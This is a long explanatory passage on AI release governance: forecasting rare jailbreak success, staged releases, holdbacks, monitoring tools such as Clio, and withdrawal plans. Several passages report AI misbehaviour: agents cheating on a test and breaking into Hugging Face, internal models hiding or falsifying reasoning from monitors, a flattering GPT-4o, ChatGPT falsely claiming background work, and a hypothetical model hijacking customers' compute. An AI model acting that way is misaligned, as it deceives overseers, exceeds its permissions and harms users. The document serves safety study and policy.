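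Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 queries works once in a million tries (10<sup>−6</sup>) and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the method predicts that it will shrink by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance that the worst query works on one try |
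|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | About 1 in 15 |

A developer that saw only refusals in its test would have good reason to worry about the last row.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are the more worrying errors because they make a model look safer than it is. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

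The forecasts reached at most a few hundred thousand queries, while popular models receive billions. They also depend on future queries resembling the test queries, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers will adapt. A more basic limit for capability surprises is that the tester has to specify the behaviour before measuring how often it occurs, so the method can show that a known kind of failure will become common at scale but can't reveal a kind that nobody has thought of. It would be most useful between release stages, when a developer could use live data to estimate how far it can expand access before the risk gets too high.

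### Learning by contact

OpenAI calls its practice of releasing models step by step iterative deployment. In its April post on trusted access, OpenAI wrote that it learns most from careful real-world use, with improvements along the way. It has also long argued that society needs time to adjust to each advance. People use models in ways testers don't imagine, and banks, schools and legislators tend to prepare only for what they have seen. On this view, a series of modest releases is safer than years of secrecy followed by a sudden, very large advance.

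But releasing a model to find its faults also exposes people to them. The people who reveal a fault are often the ones it hurts, as with the GPT-4o users whose doubts and anger the model encouraged. Victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help may never have used the model. Release is also a suitable way to discover only those harms that society can survive and learn from, and nobody should use it to test whether a model can help start an epidemic.

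Both sides are partly right, and much of their disagreement is about how much contact with users is necessary. Some contact is needed, but that doesn't mean a model should go to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic learned from Glasswing's first 50 or so partners, within weeks and without a public release, that repairing software had become the bottleneck. Garrity thinks the company probably hadn't anticipated this. Rare faults, however, may take millions of conversations to find. It therefore makes sense for a developer to widen access quickly when the plausible failures are mild, and to keep access to a small, trusted group for much longer when one failure could be catastrophic.

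### Where staging stops protecting

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because its tests had revealed the model's hacking abilities. If the tests had missed them, the company might well have released the model to everyone in April. A promise to stage the release of dangerous models therefore depends on recognising the danger. To work even when a model surprises its developers, the promise has to cover every new frontier model, including those that look harmless. That would delay many harmless models by a few weeks.

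Early users also differ from later ones. Glasswing's partners were mostly professionals protecting their own software, so developers could learn from them what the model did for defenders, but not much about what criminals, lonely people or bored teenagers would do with it. More conversations with the same partners wouldn't fix this. The statistical limits above apply only if the next group behaves like the last one, so each stage should add new kinds of users, not only more users.

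A head start doesn't last long either. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had broadly deployed GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated Critical for hacking, by early September, five months after Glasswing began. Most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched at that point. The US export controls imposed on Fable 5 in mid-June also restricted Mythos 5, which interrupted defenders' use of it during those months. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable two weeks later.

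Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI also restricted its model, at first limiting Astra to defensive tasks and blocking exploit writing, with more advanced work to follow for trusted users. Defenders therefore kept some of their advantage, but only because a competitor chose to be careful, since one company's staged release can't protect people from a model that another company releases in full.

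Open-weight models are the hardest case because a developer can't recall published weights. OpenAI predicted in February that models with strong hacking skills would soon be widely available from several providers, some with open weights. A developer can still run a model on its own servers first, give access to progressively larger groups, and release the weights last, but it has to find every important surprise before it publishes the weights.

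## Holding a model back

A developer that isn't sure what it has built can also wait. A holdback is a decision or standing rule not to train, use or release a model for a set time or until a condition is met. In a staged release, the developer gives a few people access and observes the results, while a holdback rules out some use of the model for everyone. Holdbacks rarely rule out every use, so a company may still use a model to write its own code while withholding it from customers.

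AI companies held models back at four different stages in 2026. The stage matters at least as much as the length of the wait, because it determines what the developer can learn during the wait and which dangers persist.

### Where the wait falls

Anthropic held back its next model at the earliest possible point, before pretraining, which it postponed from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and better alignment (how reliably a model does what its developer intends) than it could offer at the time. It is using the delay to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*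 (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says that Anthropic may extend the delay beyond January if management is not satisfied with the progress.

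Delaying training prevents every danger the new model could pose for as long as the delay lasts, since nobody can misuse, steal or lose control of a model that doesn't exist. The developer can use six weeks before training to improve its safeguards, but it learns nothing in that time about the model itself, including what the safeguards will have to contain.

The next point at which a lab can hold a model back is before internal use. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review before using it inside the company. The only trigger was that a new model was ready. A day is long enough to run many automated tests, but problems can take longer to develop. In July, OpenAI's agents took about four days to go from cheating on their test to breaking into Hugging Face. Johnson quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that the company has since delayed full internal deployment of another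 frontier model and limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

A developer can also let staff use a model for most things but keep it away from research on its successor. Anthropic is trying this as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) gives the exact wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wait ends after 14 days, whatever testing has found by then. Amodei made no promise about what Anthropic will do with the model during that time, so the value of the wait depends on how thoroughly people test the model.

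Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait from every company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend it. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him describing it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

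The last point is before release, and here there are three cases from 2026:

- OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, after the July break-in, and took the precautions described earlier. By early September it had rated the model Critical for hacking and released it broadly.
- In September OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. A cancelled release has no end date and no condition to meet. It also doesn't delete the weights, so any danger the model poses inside the company can remain.
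- Anthropic halted general release of new frontier models after finding that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable ones. Its staff are improving the classifiers, and the halt lasts until they succeed.

### Clocks and conditions

Some of these waits end on a set date, and others end when a condition is met. A condition is clearly better when the developer already knows what is wrong. If the misuse classifiers are too weak, for example, a fixed 14-day wait would allow the model's release even if they hadn't improved.

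An unknown danger is harder to cover with a release condition, because somebody has to specify the condition in advance, as with a capability threshold. Anthropic's classifiers could meet the required standard and still miss a dangerous ability in a field they don't cover. A fixed delay gives people a chance to discover a danger nobody has named, but it ends on schedule even if nobody has looked for one.

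One possible answer is to broaden the condition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits that developers would agree not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Better monitoring would help with many dangers that nobody has listed, so this condition is much broader than a test of one classifier. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better).

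A developer could, however, satisfy the measure without respecting its purpose. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text badly but be just as dangerous. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a rule requiring the developer to write a convincing safety argument. Pachocki himself acknowledged other problems, including that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining.

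A developer could also game a waiting period by starting the clock on an early copy of a model, training it further during the wait, and deploying a much stronger version the day the wait ends. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes to address this by having the developer file a hash with an outside auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so the developer can't quietly substitute a different model later. For a set number of days after filing, the developer may use that copy only for safety testing.

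The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because stronger models have problems that take longer to show up, such as those involving large groups of agents, very long tasks or memory. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any copy became substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. An auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for instance if a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it. This exception is sensible because the wait could otherwise block the best available response to a surprise.

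For a developer worried about both known and unknown dangers, the best arrangement is probably to hold the model back for a minimum period, with conditions that can only lengthen it. Anthropic's training delay roughly follows this pattern, since it lasts "at least six weeks" and can be extended. Its weakness is that the condition is the satisfaction of management, which also has a product to ship.

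### What a delay is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model has a hidden danger that would cost $1 billion if the model were released. Delaying the release would cost $10 million. Releasing now has an expected loss of 5% × $1 billion, or $50 million.

Delaying a release prevents harm only if people find the danger during the delay. Suppose their chance of finding it is q, and that whenever they find it, they do so in time to prevent the harm. The delay then saves 50 × q on average, which is more than the 10 it loses only if q is more than 20%. If the delay would catch such a danger one time in ten, it would save 5 on average and lose 10, and the developer would do better to release the model or find a better test.

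Holding a model back is worthwhile when q is greater than c/(p × L), where q is the chance that the delay finds a danger if there is one, p is the chance of the danger, L is the loss it would cause and c is the cost of the delay. If L is 1,000, c is 10 and p is 20%, the delay only needs a better than 5% chance of finding the danger. If p is 1% instead, the expected loss is 10, so even a delay certain to find the danger would only break even.

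This still overstates the benefit of waiting, because finding the danger helps only if the developer acts on it and the harm hasn't already happened inside the company. If a is the chance that the discovery changes the decision, and k is the share of the harm that holding the model back can still prevent, the delay saves 50 × q × a × k.

| Chance of finding the danger (q) | Chance of acting on it (a) | Share of harm still preventable (k) | Average saving | Saving minus the cost of 10 |
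|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 25 | 15 |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25 | −3.75 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 25.6 | 15.6 |

A delay that looks good when people consider only whether time brings knowledge can easily be a loss if the other two numbers are less than perfect, so both are worth estimating.

### Does time bring knowledge, and does knowledge change anything?

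Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay calling for a slowdown, that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up with capabilities. That is plausible for work that people already know how to do, like securing a server. For an undiscovered danger, the benefit of extra time depends on how hard the danger is to find. The table below assumes that testers have the same chance of finding it on each day of the wait.

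| Length of the wait | Danger with a 10% chance of discovery per day | 1% per day | 0.1% per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 14 days | 77% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 42 days | 99% | 34% | 4.1% |
| 90 days | Over 99.9% | 60% | 8.6% |

If the delay with a loss of 10 lasted six weeks, each day of waiting loses about 0.24. Assuming again that finding the danger always prevents the harm, the first day of testing in the middle column saves 0.5 on average. Each later day saves slightly less, so waiting remains worthwhile for about two and a half months. If the danger is easy to find, about a month is enough. In the last column, the first day saves only 0.05, so no wait is worthwhile.

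That last result is a bit counterintuitive, since it means the dangers that are hardest to find give a developer the least reason to wait. It has to limit the damage from those dangers in some other way, such as by admitting users gradually. The developer doesn't know which column it's in, but it can improve its odds by using the time well, because the daily chance of discovery depends on who is looking and is zero if nobody runs the model.

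None of this applies directly to a delay before training, because there is no model to test yet. The value of that delay depends on the chance that safeguards finished during it would contain a danger that would otherwise get through. Better protection for model weights, for example, would help regardless of what the model turned out to be capable of.

OpenAI has a mixed record of acting on concerns about its models. It ended its August pause more worried about Astra than when it began, but released the model within weeks, with stronger safeguards because of what it had learned. When GPT-4o's testers felt that something was off in 2025, OpenAI released the model without changing its plans. But it dropped GPT-6.1 completely.

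A company may also learn something alarming and feel that it can't respond without losing its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using its lead over competitors to pause for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, a problem that took three months to fix would force the company either to fall behind or to continue without fixing it.

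In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks a company can make this choice less stark. It could stop its capabilities work on terms that suit its own teams, move the people involved to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resume training if nobody else follows. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff is a small step in this direction. A company is more likely to pause over a vague worry if it doesn't think it is risking the whole business. Irving also warns that deciding whether other companies have followed means relying on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to act on.

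### Keeping the best models inside

The remaining number, k, depends on whether keeping a model inside the lab also contains the danger. This had become a practical question by late 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Her sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some people thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

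Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, which is good evidence that the fear is real and not confined to a few eccentrics. It doesn't show how many staff share the fear, and frightened people are presumably more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources also disagreed about the remedy, so the story isn't evidence of general support for internal-only models.

Keeping a model internal has some advantages. Strangers can't ask it for an exploit, and jailbreaks matter much less when the company knows who every user is. The public can still benefit in some ways. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can read a proof without access to the model. Some people want to extend this approach by having companies offer products for science, mathematics or business while keeping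 the underlying model to themselves. Anthropic's Mythos 5 security scans already work this way.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The break-in at Hugging Face is a strong example, since OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Mills's sources give two reasons to expect more trouble of this kind: more capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards, and the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

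How much a holdback contains depends on both the kind of danger and the point at which the company stops.

| The developer holds the model back before ... | Misuse by outsiders | The model's own harmful actions | Theft of the weights | Faster progress to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training | Prevented for now | Prevented for now | Prevented for now | Reduced, but research continues |
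| internal use | Prevented unless someone steals the weights | Reduced, but tests still run the model | Not prevented | Prevented for now |
| research on the next model | Depends on release | Not prevented in other work | Not prevented | Reduced |
| release | Prevented unless someone steals the weights | Not prevented inside the company | Not prevented | Not prevented |

In the value-of-waiting example, then, k could be close to 100% for a model whose only danger is that criminals would use it, and close to zero for one that attacks other companies' servers during a test. Keeping a model internal is a good response to the first problem but a poor one to the second, unless the company also limits what the model can reach. Anthropic's spokesperson more or less argued this by saying that the company's responsibility covers how it uses models itself. The same point counts against treating Anthropic's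 own halt to general release as sufficient by itself.

A permanent internal-only policy would also reduce the other numbers. People outside the company helped find all five surprises from 2020 to 2025 described earlier, and they can't find faults in a model they never see. Only the developer's own staff and the evaluators it admits could look for them. Meanwhile the model would still help build its successor, so the company would learn more slowly about models that were improving just as fast.

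### How much time a delay buys

Some holdbacks are meant to slow the whole approach to dangerous AI as well as to reveal faults in one model. Anthropic's training delay does very little to slow that approach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it says its modelling probably underestimates this effect slightly (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

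The group estimates that Anthropic recovers about 39 or 40 of the 42 days, because it delayed a training run and didn't stop research. Its staff and existing models can improve training methods in November and December, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. annawang calls this stock of better methods waiting for the next run an "algorithmic overhang".

Waiting periods before a new model is used in research do more, because they slow the research itself, but they don't stop it. Gould and Bostock, who ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model separately, explain that researchers continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

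| Measure | Estimated delay | Until what |
|---|---|---|
| One training run, six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
| | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| | 37 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
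| | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |

These figures all come from the same family of models, so they aren't independent confirmations, and Lifland describes the uncertainty about the longer waits as high. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he also generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Still, the comparison between the rows, in which a short wait that recurs with every model beats a longer one that happens once, is probably more reliable than any one number.

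Häggström, a mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, and research stops completely during each 14-day wait, the trial delays that model by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that even 84 is too high, because research continues during the waits.

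Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, his own proposals would gain much less time than that. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the rapid takeoff of AI research by about a year. They think even this probably isn't enough. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. It favours using both if politics allows, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long term.

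In Anthropic's defence, the company gave better security and alignment as the main reasons for its delay, and the number of days until dangerous capabilities arrive doesn't measure either of them. If the weights are much harder to steal in January than they were in November, the delay has achieved something even if the next model is as capable as it would have been. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), also objects that this "isn't just a delay", because Anthropic has moved researchers from capabilities to safety. An estimate that assumes research continues as before would leave out the effect of that move, though the effect may be small if AI models are now doing much of the work those researchers left behind.

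Another commenter, Archimedes, asks whether the pause is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on reinforcement learning anyway. Jacob Young replies that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause, given how publicly Amodei announced it. That is somewhat reassuring, but it would be better not to depend on a whistleblower. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that outsiders can't verify even a delay in internal use without audited reports of how a company uses its computing power, because the company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

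If the estimate of 2 to 3 days is right, the company also loses much less than six weeks of technical progress from a six-week delay, a point Anthropic's critics don't emphasise. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true commercially, since a late product loses sales. In the earlier example, with a loss of 2 instead of 10, a delay would be worthwhile if it had just over a 4% chance of preventing the harm.

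## Monitoring after release and withdrawing a model

Waiting helps least with the dangers that are hardest to find, so some models will be released with dangers that nobody has found. As Anthropic's Jack Clark said of released systems in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), "you don't know the full scope of the capabilities". Monitoring after release means systematically observing what people do with a model and how it behaves, to find what the tests missed. It protects people only if the developer can withdraw the model, which means restricting it, going back to an earlier version, or removing it or one of its functions.

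### Watching for listed dangers

Most monitoring looks for dangers that somebody has already written down. A misuse classifier flags requests or answers that fit a known category, such as help with malware. The system then blocks the answer or alerts a reviewer, who reads the conversation and decides whether the user broke the rules. If so, the company can ban the account. This is fast, and it can stop a harmful answer before the user sees it.

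Dangerous conversations are hard to detect reliably because they are so rare. Suppose a product handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will send reviewers 99 real cases and about 100,000 false alarms. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, warn that staff who see too many false alarms stop treating alerts as emergencies. They suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering an answer, and a high one for drastic responses, such as shutting the model down.

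A better classifier would reduce the false alarms, but it would still detect only the categories it was built to detect. A malware classifier would not have flagged the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Looking for what is not on the list

Anthropic built a tool called Clio partly to find problems that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

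1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as the task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. A program converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
3. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which an analyst browses for anything odd.
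5. If a group looks suspicious, a few authorised staff read the conversations behind it and decide what to do.

Clio doesn't require anyone to name a danger in advance, although an analyst still has to recognise one when it appears. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Anthropic used Clio to find a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judged them one at a time would have had no grounds for flagging any of them. Together they led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts producing spam, which it banned. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. It knew that its testers couldn't anticipate every risk, so it also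 ran Clio after the release. The results helped staff refine their safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't describe any dangerous new ability found this way, so their evidence is stronger for unexpected uses of a model than for unexpected abilities.

Clio can also find errors in the classifiers. The researchers had a model rate how worrying each group of conversations was and compared the ratings with how often the classifiers flagged each group. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

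Clio's main weakness is detecting rare behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also normally discards small groups to protect privacy. If a run covers 100,000 conversations and discards groups of fewer than 50, a behaviour has to occur about once in 2,000 conversations to appear in the results. A run of that size cost about $49 in 2024. Collecting 50 examples of a one-in-a-million behaviour would take 50 million conversations and, at the same price, about $24,000. A large developer can easily afford this, but Clio would also have to put those 50 conversations in the same group, and the researchers warn that it may group rare topics badly.

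OpenAI has tried starting from users' reactions instead. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a system in which AI models search old ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. The models work out whether ChatGPT caused this, quote the evidence and group similar cases. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one conversation, a user wanted a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows without a backup. In another, ChatGPT said it would work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

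Monitoring that looks for upset users can miss harm that users enjoy. People liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, at least at first, and a criminal who gets a working exploit has no reason to be upset. Sheahan describes a case where ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system found it only because the messages the user wanted rewritten sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

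Simpler methods depend on people outside the company. When a user complains, staff try to reproduce the problem, check whether others have it and look for the cause. This works well for faults that users notice and dislike. In a bug bounty, the company pays people to report jailbreaks, and staff confirm each one and fix the weakness. Bounties can reveal attacks the company never imagined, but the company usually chooses the target. Someone attacking Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers for a reward is unlikely to discover a danger in another field.

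Outside researchers can ask questions that the company wouldn't. In spring 2026 Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR run their own studies on roughly 250,000 conversations with Clio, a tool now called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the categories of answers and their percentages. The Stanford group found that over half the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, more than earlier research had suggested. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it couldn't block a finding for being inconvenient.

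However, these studies are a poor way to catch urgent problems. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. A badly worded question can also put conversations in misleading categories, and these mistakes are hard to detect because nobody can read the originals.

### Where nobody is looking

All these methods need data, and some customers don't provide any. Clio excludes certain trusted organisations whose agreements say that Anthropic won't retain their data. Its published results leave out business customers, and its safety investigations cover only part of the traffic from software that connects directly to Claude. Sheahan's study used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it. Business customers are probably the most likely to connect a model to important systems, so a developer may know least about some of a model's most consequential uses.

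Monitoring also has gaps when people use a model through another company's product. The developer may see a request without knowing who made it, and if a partner runs its own copy of the model, the developer may not see the request at all. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers record who has access to each model, how they access it and where it runs, and arrange to share security data with partners. These measures don't help with open weights, because the developer can't see how people use downloaded copies and may learn of a problem only from a journalist or a victim.

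Even with complete data, people may not recognise what they are looking at. A criminal can split a task between several companies' models so that each part looks innocent, or spread it over months so that no one connects the parts. A new ability may also show up only in conversations that don't look suspicious. GPT-4o could identify where many photographs were taken for most of a year before o3 made this ability widely known, and an analyst who saw a group of conversations about holiday pictures could easily have missed it. Tamkin and colleagues therefore warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

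### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and many would object to a company searching those conversations for anything unusual. Clio is meant to make this acceptable by showing analysts only summaries of large groups of conversations. In Anthropic's own audit of 5,000 conversations, no group contained private information.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a much worse result from an attack on a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and the extracted histories were almost always correct. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when Clio analysed more of them. Anthropic questioned how practical the attack would be, but accepted the general risk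 and described several possible defences. Imperial College London's outside audit of the 2026 pilot failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers like theirs, and that publishing summaries and admitting more researchers gives such attackers an opportunity and a motive.

They think only a formal mathematical guarantee of privacy would be sufficient. That would be a real improvement for research on how people use AI, but it conflicts with the search for rare dangers. If no one person's conversation can noticeably affect the results, the results won't reveal one person's attempt to make a weapon.

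Anthropic deals with this conflict by running Clio differently for safety work. It removes the minimum group size and the final privacy check, lets staff trace results to individual accounts, and limits access to a small number of authorised people. This is a serious intrusion, and users have to trust the company to limit it. It is easiest to defend if a rule sets when the extra scrutiny ends and if it takes place in the weeks after a major release, when the developer knows least about the model.

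### The range of corrections

A developer that finds a problem can do more than leave the model alone or switch it off. O'Brien and colleagues divide the possible corrections into five kinds. The last column gives a problem that each kind would suit.

| Correction | What the developer might do | Suitable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban some accounts, or admit only an approved list | A few people are misusing the model |
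| Restrict frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Automated agents cause harm through sheer volume |
| Restrict functions | Filter answers, shorten sessions or stop customers from retraining the model | The danger is confined to one ability |
| Restrict uses | Bar high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools | The model is safe in conversation but not when it acts |
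| Shut down | Take the model off the market, power it off or delete it | Nobody can isolate the danger |

Developers can combine restrictions on functions with restrictions on users. A company that finds its model helping with cyberattacks might turn off the model's tools for the public but leave them on for approved security teams. Microsoft's 2023 limit on the length of Bing conversations restricted a function and didn't affect most people's searches.

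Going back to an older model is often the best choice when the fault is new, because customers keep a working service, but it's a mistake if the older model has the same fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' imagined scenarios, a model hacks into other customers' requests to get more computing power for its task. The developer removes it and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same.

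Corrections are also much easier early on. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone depended on either. A year after a model's release, a hospital may have built its appointment system around it and a bank may use it for fraud checks, so shutting it down could cause harm. A developer should therefore watch a model most closely in its first days, when it can still withdraw the model with little disruption.

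A correction can also be temporary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure, then restored some access with better tests and monitoring.

### What has to be ready beforehand

A company that starts planning only after it discovers a problem with a released model will probably act too late. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and their most sensitive customers agree in advance on a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract should let the developer restrict the model in an emergency and exempt such restrictions from any uptime guarantee, because otherwise the developer could face financial pressure to restore a dangerous model.

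Customers also need a warning. The developer should know which of them run services where an interruption could hurt someone, and contact those customers first. An email may be enough for someone who uses the model to draft letters, but not for an emergency call centre.

Staff should rehearse the plan, and O'Brien and colleagues want the training to include unfamiliar behaviour, because practising only for a bioweapon request or a stolen password would prepare staff only for problems the company already expects. The plan can't specify the cause of unfamiliar behaviour, but it can set general severity levels and temporary measures to use during the investigation, and list the people to call.

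Finally, someone has to be able to shut the model down when senior staff are unavailable. In the scenario about stolen computing power, customers start getting irrelevant answers at one in the morning. When unsatisfactory answers exceed a set limit, the system automatically cuts off all but a short list of essential users. By five o'clock the security team has worked out that someone or something is hacking the requests, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without further approval. Nobody yet knows that the model itself is responsible, but the leader doesn't need to establish that before acting.

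The same researchers also describe Toyota's andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop it. Giving more people this power will lead to some unnecessary stops. These stops are acceptable if the first response is mild and quick to undo, but less so if one nervous employee can shut down a service that hospitals depend on.

### Do safety frameworks provide for new risks?

A developer that finds an unlisted danger should also update its list. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) checked whether twelve developers had promised to do this. They scored each developer's framework on 65 criteria, which they derived from a risk management framework by Campos and others that draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the developer's framework doesn't mention the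 practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed the results for consistency.

Two of the criteria are whether the developer has a process for finding risks after release and whether it has a way to add them to its analysis of how harm could occur.

| Developer | Finds new risks | Adds them to its analysis | Combined score |
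|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Cohere | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Amazon, NVIDIA, xAI | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Meta did best because it described regular exercises to imagine new threats and said these might lead it to add "entirely new risk domains". But Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's process for adding them starts only when a model can carry out a threat from beginning to end, which could be too late. Meta has since replaced the framework they scored. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

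Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies' frameworks promise, not what the companies do, and they used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. This explains why Anthropic got only 5% even though it built Clio and had the highest overall score, at 34%. The low score is still informative, because a company can stop using a monitoring tool without breaking its framework if the framework doesn't mention the tool.

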